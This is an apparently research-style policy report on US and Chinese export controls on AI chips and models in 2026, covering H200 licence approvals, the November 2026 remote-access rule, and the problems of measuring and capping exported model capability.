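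BIS had approved 21 of 54 applications, returned nine without a decision and refused one, and it was still reviewing the other 23, according to *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). The returned applications included five for more than 1.1 million Nvidia chips in all, which ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba's cloud business wanted for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

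BIS often approved 75,000 chips per buyer from each manufacturer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, list these among others:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
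| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

The total that BIS approved is very close to the CNAS estimate of 890,000, but this is probably a coincidence, because the cap applies to each product separately. Nvidia's licences covered at most 655,000 chips, within its estimated allowance of 850,000. Half of AMD's estimated American sales of the MI325X would equal only about 41,000 H200s, but BIS approved more than five times as many AMD chips, 225,000, for the three buyers in the table alone.

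Epoch AI may have greatly underestimated AMD's sales. BIS may have expected AMD to ship only part of the licensed amount, since the text limits exports and not licences, or officials may have used the discretion that worried CNAS. The published approvals do not reveal which explanation is right, but they show that adding up licences is a poor way to tell whether an exporter has stayed under a ratio cap.

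The committee objected mainly to the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together received approval for 272,000 chips, are on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly work with the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted whether the Commerce Department had done "any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The objection to the buyers is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because of the timing. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* explains that the Pentagon listed them in February 2026, withdrew the list, and restored them only in June, after BIS had approved the licences. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Being on the list does not by itself bar exports.

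### China's own limit

In December 2025, as soon as Trump announced the sales, Chinese regulators called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed. The regulators were considering import limits that would depend on how many Chinese chips each company bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By mid-January, customs officials had reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary. CNAS noted that China published no formal ban, which left the government free to tighten or relax the policy at any time.

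The effects of the two governments are hard to separate for the first half of the year. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). BIS was slow to process applications, and Nvidia later said its licences had taken more than six months. The BIS records from 11 May mark every approved sale as not shipped.

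By July about ten Chinese companies had American approval, but Kessler told Congress that "very few" chips had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under import licences that the Chinese government granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, compared with 75,000 in the BIS records, and reported that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

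The Chinese permits covered far fewer chips. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carried a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. That is about 13% of what a company with an American licence for 75,000 Nvidia chips could have bought. Chinese officials had reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than a quarter of the CNAS estimate of the American cap. They wanted companies to train models on the H200s and run the finished models on Chinese processors.

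The same report says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. If so, Nvidia had already used about 70% of its estimated allowance, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. But the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200 and other chips, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that is at most 80,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Sales in the previous quarter had been smaller. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources' figure was too high.

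Imports were low despite strong demand. By the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which fall outside the cap and are weak enough to export under American rules. The order was worth more than $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia delivers only a tenth of it, it will still earn more than it did from licensed Hopper products in the October quarter.

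China's restrictions lend some support to Huang's argument. The Chinese government evidently believed that large imports of H200s would hold back domestic chipmakers, which is what Huang had told American officials. But the policy could not have that effect unless China allowed large imports, and China admitted only enough chips to relieve its developers' most urgent shortages.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS had announced its new rule on rented computing power the day before, and Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had left the company a week earlier. Jacob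 Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The American cap therefore had little effect on how many H200s entered mainland China in 2026. It could matter later, because the unused part does not expire at year's end. If China opened its market and Nvidia resumed shipping, the ratio would still allow hundreds of thousands of chips, and any already in Hong Kong would only need to be moved across the border.

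## Counting computing power rented abroad: the rule of November 2026

The H200 cap counts chips that go to China. Neither that cap nor an annual ceiling on shipments to China would count chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. IFP estimates that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). In November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to export to China. They could have rented the chips abroad or obtained smuggled ones. A worldwide ceiling on shipments would count rented chips when they reached Malaysia, but it would not show who used them.

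BIS tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment.

### When a data centre's chips need a licence

Renting out computing power triggers the licence requirement, but the requirement applies to moving the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. An exporter who is aware of a high probability that this is the case counts as knowing it. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

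National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to cross the threshold. For GB300s, which come in racks of 72, the number depends on which TPP specification is used. National Law Review uses 54,000 TPP per chip, which puts three racks at 11.7 million, just under the threshold. At the 60,000 TPP that IFP lists, three racks total 13 million and exceed it.

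The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there are not exports. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering this control.

Chips in separate buildings abroad are counted together if the data centres are linked. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites are linked when they share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. If a cloud company pools 400 H100s in Singapore with 400 in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese developer, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the chips need a licence. If the two sites run separately, each counts as 6.3 million TPP.

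The control also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Japan imports 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan and requires a licence for it. WilmerHale points out that whoever holds the chips must get the licence, even if they had no part in importing them. An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use would require one.

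Sellers have to check their customers' customers. BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's screening records, which must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers an unrestricted customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted company. That would include a Singaporean start-up that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai.

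The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. The computing power must serve such systems exclusively, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates new content does not qualify, so chips used both to rank videos and to generate advertisements would lose the exemption. Because the same hardware could run either kind of software, BIS would have to find out what the chips were running to check the exemption.

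### Whose use counts towards the 12 million

Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre. If BIS adds them together, the site exceeds the threshold, but if it counts each customer separately, each is well below it. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive at a site or group of linked sites, and most other law firms also use the plural. A second National Law Review article describes the test as access for "a company". Adding the customers together is the more likely reading and better suits the rule's purpose. Otherwise one data centre could rent 750 H100s to each of fifty Chinese companies, 37,500 in all, without exceeding the threshold.

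Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule also does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the 12 million TPP. Operators would also have to decide how to count chips that restricted and unrestricted customers use in turn. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the two groups' computing power separate.

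A control from 2023 works alongside the new one and uses a share instead of an amount. It requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now says that this has always included chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. The two tests catch different rentals:

| Rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 50% of the site? |
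| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 of a site's 100 H100s | 0.9 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 700 of a site's 10,000 H100s | 11.1 million | No | No |

Nvidia has reportedly set a similar limit, based on revenue. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that early in November the company told data-centre customers abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A data centre that charged Chinese customers half as much as others could rent them almost two-thirds of its computing power and still comply.

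### 700 chips for a year or 800 for a week

The wording that National Law Review quotes, "is providing or will provide access", contains no minimum period, so the length of a rental apparently makes no difference. The table compares two rentals on either side of the line:

| | 700 H100s for a year | 800 H100s for a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | 11.1 million TPP | 12.7 million TPP |
| Above the threshold? | No | Yes |
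| Chip-hours | 6.1 million | 134,400 |
| Operations at peak 8-bit speed | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²³ |

The year-long rental can deliver about 46 times as much computation, but only the week-long one crosses the threshold. Capacity is still a practical measure for a rule about shipments, because sellers can calculate it from the data centre's contracts before they ship any chips.

Chip-hours would take account of time, and cloud companies that charge by the hour already record them. Officials would have to weight each hour by the chip's speed, since a GB300 has almost four times the TPP of an H100. An annual allowance equal to 12 million TPP in constant use would be:

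12,000,000 TPP × 8,760 hours ≈ 105 billion TPP-hours

The 700 H100s would use 97 billion of this allowance and the 800 H100s only 2 billion. But a customer could use the whole allowance by running 39,500 H100s for one week. Barnett's estimates show that some projects need fast hardware more than a large number of total operations, and for those projects the allowance would be far looser than the present threshold. A government that cared about both speed and total operations would need to limit both.

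The number of operations performed is the closest measure of how much computation a customer gets, but it is also the hardest to count. If two customers each rented 700 H100s for a year, one might perform 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations at a fifth of peak speed and the other 1.7 × 10²⁵ at two-fifths, and the operator could not tell them apart without metering the chips. Nobody knows the total until the work is done, so the operator would have to cut a customer off mid-job when the allowance ran out. For an annual ceiling on rentals, reserved TPP-hours seem the best compromise, because they can be fixed in advance in the contract and confirmed from the invoice.

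### What would make the threshold a ceiling

The rule does not limit the total that a restricted company can rent. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of twenty large, unlinked data centres, 14,000 chips in all, and neither test would require a licence if those sites had no other restricted customers. BIS can also approve any amount above the threshold. The exception for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule repealed, did set a yearly limit on each buyer.

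To enforce a ceiling, BIS would need to know how much computing power each restricted company and its affiliates rented from every operator. Operators would have to report each customer's ultimate parent, the chip models, the capacity reserved and the dates, even for rentals below 12 million TPP. BIS would then add up the reports for each parent company and tell operators when to refuse new contracts. Under the present rule, sellers must keep screening records that they can show BIS, but those records cover who the customers are and who owns them, and need not include a running total of the computing power rented.

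In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have made cloud providers report transactions with foreign customers that could result in the training of a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) objected that the proposal ignored the US Stored Communications Act, which protects the privacy of customer records. Reports limited to the customer's parent company, chips and dates would reveal less than an account of what the customer was training, but they would still disclose customer records.

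Host governments could collect some of the data themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would show how much computing power Malaysia had and roughly how heavily operators used it, but not who the customers were.

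### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to any number of chips, for any use, whether they are shipped to those countries or transferred within them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When it reviews applications, it will consider the effect on American security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

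Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved recipients. That fits a July announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) that BIS had approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The same announcement removed the country from one of the lists of countries that need licences for such chips, so BIS would have needed a separate requirement for everyone it had not approved.

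The exemption for recipients with American headquarters extends to their foreign subsidiaries. The supplier must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The report must list the parties, their parent companies, the final destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, because the data-centre control has no exemption for American operators.

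BIS could use these reports to calculate how much computing power American companies place in each of the five countries every year, which is most of the information it would need to apply a ceiling to their shipments. Its figures for other recipients may be less accurate, because licensed chips may never ship, as with the H200.

### Objections to the rule

BIS (2026) argues that restrictions on physical shipments achieve little if a company can get the same computing power through a data centre in a third country. It says the rule treats remote access more like shipments. The argument is sound on this point, since a model trained on rented chips is no weaker than one trained on chips the developer owns.

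WilmerHale doubts BIS's legal authority partly because of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend that authority to cloud services. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but the bill has not passed. A court might still uphold the parts of the rule that apply when someone ships a chip, because export law already covers shipments. The change-of-use provision seems more open to challenge, since the chips do not move and the operator is only selling a service.

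The new reading of the 2023 control also causes trouble because it implies that some data centres have been breaking the rules for three years. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves, but Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had said that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations. That condition protects BIS's legal position, but an operator with Chinese customers could reasonably have taken the guidance as permission to carry on.

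BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). WilmerHale sees a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS will still have to interpret it and decide on the licences.

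AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. The firm expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them on chips abroad. The threshold would encourage this, because a large training run usually needs thousands of linked chips, while a company can run copies of a finished model at many small, separate sites.

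WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let each buyer import in a year without a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing data centres must have their licences.

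## Limits on exporting models and their capability

The November 2026 rule extended American controls to rented chips but abolished a control on finished models that BIS had written in January 2025. Between those dates, the United States restricted two models for less than three weeks, and China drafted a broader list. Each of these measures needed a way to identify the models worth controlling, as an annual ceiling would, but none limits how much capability a company may export in a year.

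### The American control on closed weights

BIS created the control as part of the AI Diffusion Rule and gave it the classification number 4E091. It applied to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. If a developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations to train such a model, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to any other country. Later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, counted towards the 10²⁶, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

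BIS planned to approve most applications for the 18 friendly destinations and refuse most others. Companies headquartered in the United States or a friendly destination could store weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards.

In the preamble that FR Tracker reproduces, BIS gives two reasons for being so strict. Someone who has a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. They can also copy the file and immediately send it anywhere, so a single theft could give a terrorist group the model permanently, whereas a smuggler who diverts a hundred chips has only those chips. BIS therefore planned to ask who would hold the weights and how securely, but it set no limit on the number of copies or on a year's exports.

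API access stayed unrestricted, so foreign customers could use even the most advanced models while the weights remained in secure data centres. BIS also exempted open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being.

Another exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have reason to steal a weaker one. Officials at the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, would have judged the best open-weight model by its results on widely used benchmarks, then estimated how many operations a developer needed to train a model that good. If they estimated 3 × 10²⁶, closed models trained with fewer operations would have needed no licence. A foreign developer could therefore have raised the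 American threshold by releasing a better open-weight model.

BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips that fell under American export rules. A Brazilian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the model's weights to Argentina.

No developer had to apply, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight report that in November 2026 BIS removed its general controls on models, 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained models. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of its similar provision on foreign-made chips.

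### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models in Anthropic's Claude family. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

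A ban on foreign users is hard to apply to an online service. Many foreigners live in the United States and many Americans live abroad, so the developer would have to check each user's nationality instead of blocking connections from other countries.

In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls unprecedented. Classification 4E091 was still in the regulations in June, but it would have been a weak legal basis for such a ban because BIS had written it to cover copies of the weights and leave API access unrestricted. BIS's standing advice, which WilmerHale quotes, was that supplying computing capacity was not an export, and this also weakened the legal case for a ban. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*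 objects that the administration gave little or no justification and that no published rule specifies when officials may do the same again.

The government's reasons for lifting the controls are also unclear. Cato reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House AI task force, later said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The remark suggests that officials see the controls partly as a means of pressure, but it does not show what they wanted from Anthropic or whether they got it.

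Developers have also faced less formal pressure. An executive order, also from June, called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

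In effect, the June order set a ceiling of zero on foreign use of two models for 18 days. Officials named the models, so they did not have to measure capability, and Anthropic could comply by switching the models off. But other developers cannot work out from such an order what they may export.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft addition to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government functions.

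A licence requirement would cover a wider group. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes it as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability. The model must also either have at least 2 trillion parameters (learned numbers) or rank among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the parameter threshold.

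A threshold of 2 trillion parameters may soon cover ordinary models, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. A developer might also stay below the threshold by building a smaller model that performs just as well. The ranking needs no updating because it always covers the top ten models, however good the rest become. But a developer could gain or lose the right to export a model because a competitor released a better one or withdrew one.

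AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through APIs. A Chinese developer would therefore be exporting technology if it installed a covered model on a rented server in Frankfurt, but not if customers in Frankfurt used the same model on a server in China. A developer that owned the Frankfurt server might get a licence automatically. The draft does not cover open-source technology that is already public, and exports that involve open-source AI would face simpler procedures, such as automatic licences.

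No final list is known as of early December 2026. A temporary measure has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft came out, even for deals already under way.

The three measures select models in different ways:

| | US control on weights (4E091) | US order of June 2026 | China's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models | Closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | Two named models | Models trained on important data, with 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank |
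| Use by foreigners through an API | Free | Banned | Free |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Not affected | Exempt or automatically licensed |
| Status | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Lifted after 18 days | Draft |

### How researchers measure capability

A ceiling on capability would need a number for each model. Two widely cited measures could supply one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. It treats a benchmark like an exam of a certain difficulty and a model like a student of a certain ability. In simplified form:

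expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. Researchers choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published results, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with a likely range of about 152 to 158.

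The other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR collects software tasks, times how long people take to do them, and then gives the tasks to a model. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, it fits a curve to the model's success rates and reads off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The table combines figures from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*:

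| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |

The recent figures are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of where its ability ends. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that models do much worse when METR requires 80%.

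The two measures can also give different results for the same model. Mythos looked like a leap on METR's chart, but Marcus cites an analysis that put it close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures and found no acceleration on one of them, which was based on an unusual set of programming tasks. A government that wrote one index into law would be choosing which kinds of progress to restrict.

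### Why the scores do not add up

An annual ceiling needs a quantity that officials can total, as they can total TPP. Capability scores rank models, but their sums mean nothing.

The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero point, as temperature in Celsius does, because adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all the expected benchmark scores unchanged. Suppose one company exports two models rated 130 and another exports one rated 150. The first company's total is higher, 260 to 150. If every rating were 120 points lower, the models would be rated 10, 10 and 30, and the second company's total would be higher, 30 to 20.

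METR's measure has a true zero, but its hours describe how difficult a task is, not how much work a model does. At 4 minutes each, the scores of ten copies of GPT-4 add up to the 40 minutes of a single o1. The ten copies could do ten short tasks at once, but that doesn't mean they could do one task that takes a person 40 minutes.

Many attempts by a weaker model can sometimes replace one attempt by a stronger model. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer. This helps only if someone can recognize the correct answer, and it hardly helps when the chance per attempt is close to zero. The number of attempts a weaker model needs to match a stronger one therefore depends on the task.

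### Three possible ceilings for one developer

Larkfield, an invented American company, serves three closed models to foreign customers through an API. The table gives their output in tokens.

| Model | Index score | Task length | Output abroad in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 140 | 1 hour | 60 trillion tokens |
| Medium | 150 | 4 hours | 30 trillion tokens |
| Large | 160 | 16 hours | 10 trillion tokens |

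Under a **maximum level**, the government bars Larkfield from exporting any model that scores above 155. Larkfield can't export Large, but because the rule sets only a threshold, the company can serve Small and Medium abroad in any quantity, even a hundred times as much as now. The rule also depends on a model's level staying fixed after export. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to added tools such as code interpreters and checking software. With better tools or more computation per answer, Medium might exceed 155 after foreign users already had it.

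**A yearly increase in the level.** The government lets the maximum rise by 5 points a year. If Larkfield's best model improves by 10 points a year, it falls further above the limit each year:

| | Best model | Highest score allowed abroad | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 160 | 155 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 170 | 160 | 10 |
| Year 3 | 180 | 165 | 15 |

This is a kind of annual limit, since it controls how fast the exported level may rise, but it too leaves volume unlimited. Its strictness depends on a forecast of progress. In an investigation of Anthropic, summarized in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A government that had fixed the yearly increase at the old pace would now be unintentionally blocking the export of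 about half of each year's progress. Officials would also have to choose between one maximum for the whole industry and a separate one for each company. If every company could add 5 points to its own previous best, a developer that was behind could never legally catch up in foreign markets.

**Use weighted by capability.** The government multiplies each model's foreign output by a weight for its capability and caps the total. This is the only one of the three that responds to volume, and Larkfield could meter it. But the result depends on the weights:

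| Weight per trillion tokens | Small | Medium | Large | Large's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index score | 8,400 | 4,500 | 1,600 | 11% |
| 1, doubling every 10 points | 60 | 60 | 40 | 25% |
| Task length in hours | 60 | 120 | 160 | 47% |

If Larkfield had reached its ceiling, it could serve another trillion tokens from Large by cutting Small's output by 1.1 trillion, 4 trillion or 16 trillion tokens, depending on the row. Neither index provides a way to judge which of these trades is fair. If index scores were used as the weights, the ceiling would be little more than a limit on tokens.

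This ceiling would also reward Larkfield for giving a model away. If Larkfield published Small's weights, foreigners could run the model on their own machines, and 60 trillion tokens would disappear from the count. In the first row, that would free 58% of the allowance. Theft of the weights would also lower the count, because customers would move to the stolen copy.

A government could avoid adding capability scores by using them only to decide which models to count, and capping the computing power that developers use to serve those models abroad. Larkfield's Large would count in full and Small would not count. The cap would still miss published and stolen weights, but computing power, unlike capability scores, can be added across models.

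### Training compute as a substitute

BIS chose the number of training operations as the measure for 4E091 because developers can count them before a model is finished, whereas benchmark results come afterwards. It called this count a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. BIS supported the choice in the preamble by saying that more computation improves performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing both the architecture and their training methods.

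Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by January 2027. BIS meant its threshold of 10²⁶ operations to cover the generation of models after those of 2024. Because the threshold was fixed, a developer could soon have used a ninth as many operations to train a model as capable as one that had met the threshold in January 2025, and exported it freely.

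The pretraining losses that OpenAI published for its models in November 2026 are evidence that the relationship is also irregular. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts unseen text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's task length rose about 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Most of the progress came from later stages of training and from "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. The later training would have counted towards 4E091's threshold, but the computation done while answering would not.

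Then pretraining itself sped up, starting with GPT-5.3. By thezvi's reading, the loss fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and fell further in OpenAI's next, unreleased model. Better methods probably explain part of the drop. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought more efficient use of computation accounted for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

These figures have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. Even if the sudden drop in 2026 is partly an artefact, the earlier period shows that capability can rise greatly while the loss barely changes.

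OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that developers would agree on common limits. Like the Epoch index, the loss would not work as the unit for an export ceiling, because adding two models' losses gives no useful total. It also leaves out any capability gained after pretraining, and companies that use different data or tokens would get different scores for equally good models.

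### Open-weight models from other countries

If the United States barred Larkfield from exporting models that scored above 155 and a Chinese developer then published one that scored 157, foreign customers could switch to it. Larkfield would lose the sales, and the limit would not keep that level of capability from anyone. 4E091 dealt with this problem by exempting models weaker than the best open one, so the exemption covered more models each time a stronger open one was published. How low the United States could usefully set a limit would therefore depend on what developers elsewhere published.

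That bound has been rising. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek significantly narrowed the gap with American companies in the summer of 2026, and that Chinese companies tend to share their weights. China's draft list would do little to change this, since it promises automatic licences for open-source exports. An American limit on API access could make matters worse for Washington, because Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how customers use their models and cut off those who misuse them, but nobody can cut off a customer who has downloaded Kimi K3.

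American developers publish weights too, and the law may not allow the government to stop them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution and argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech either way. A ceiling that exempted published weights would avoid the question but would give developers another reason to publish.

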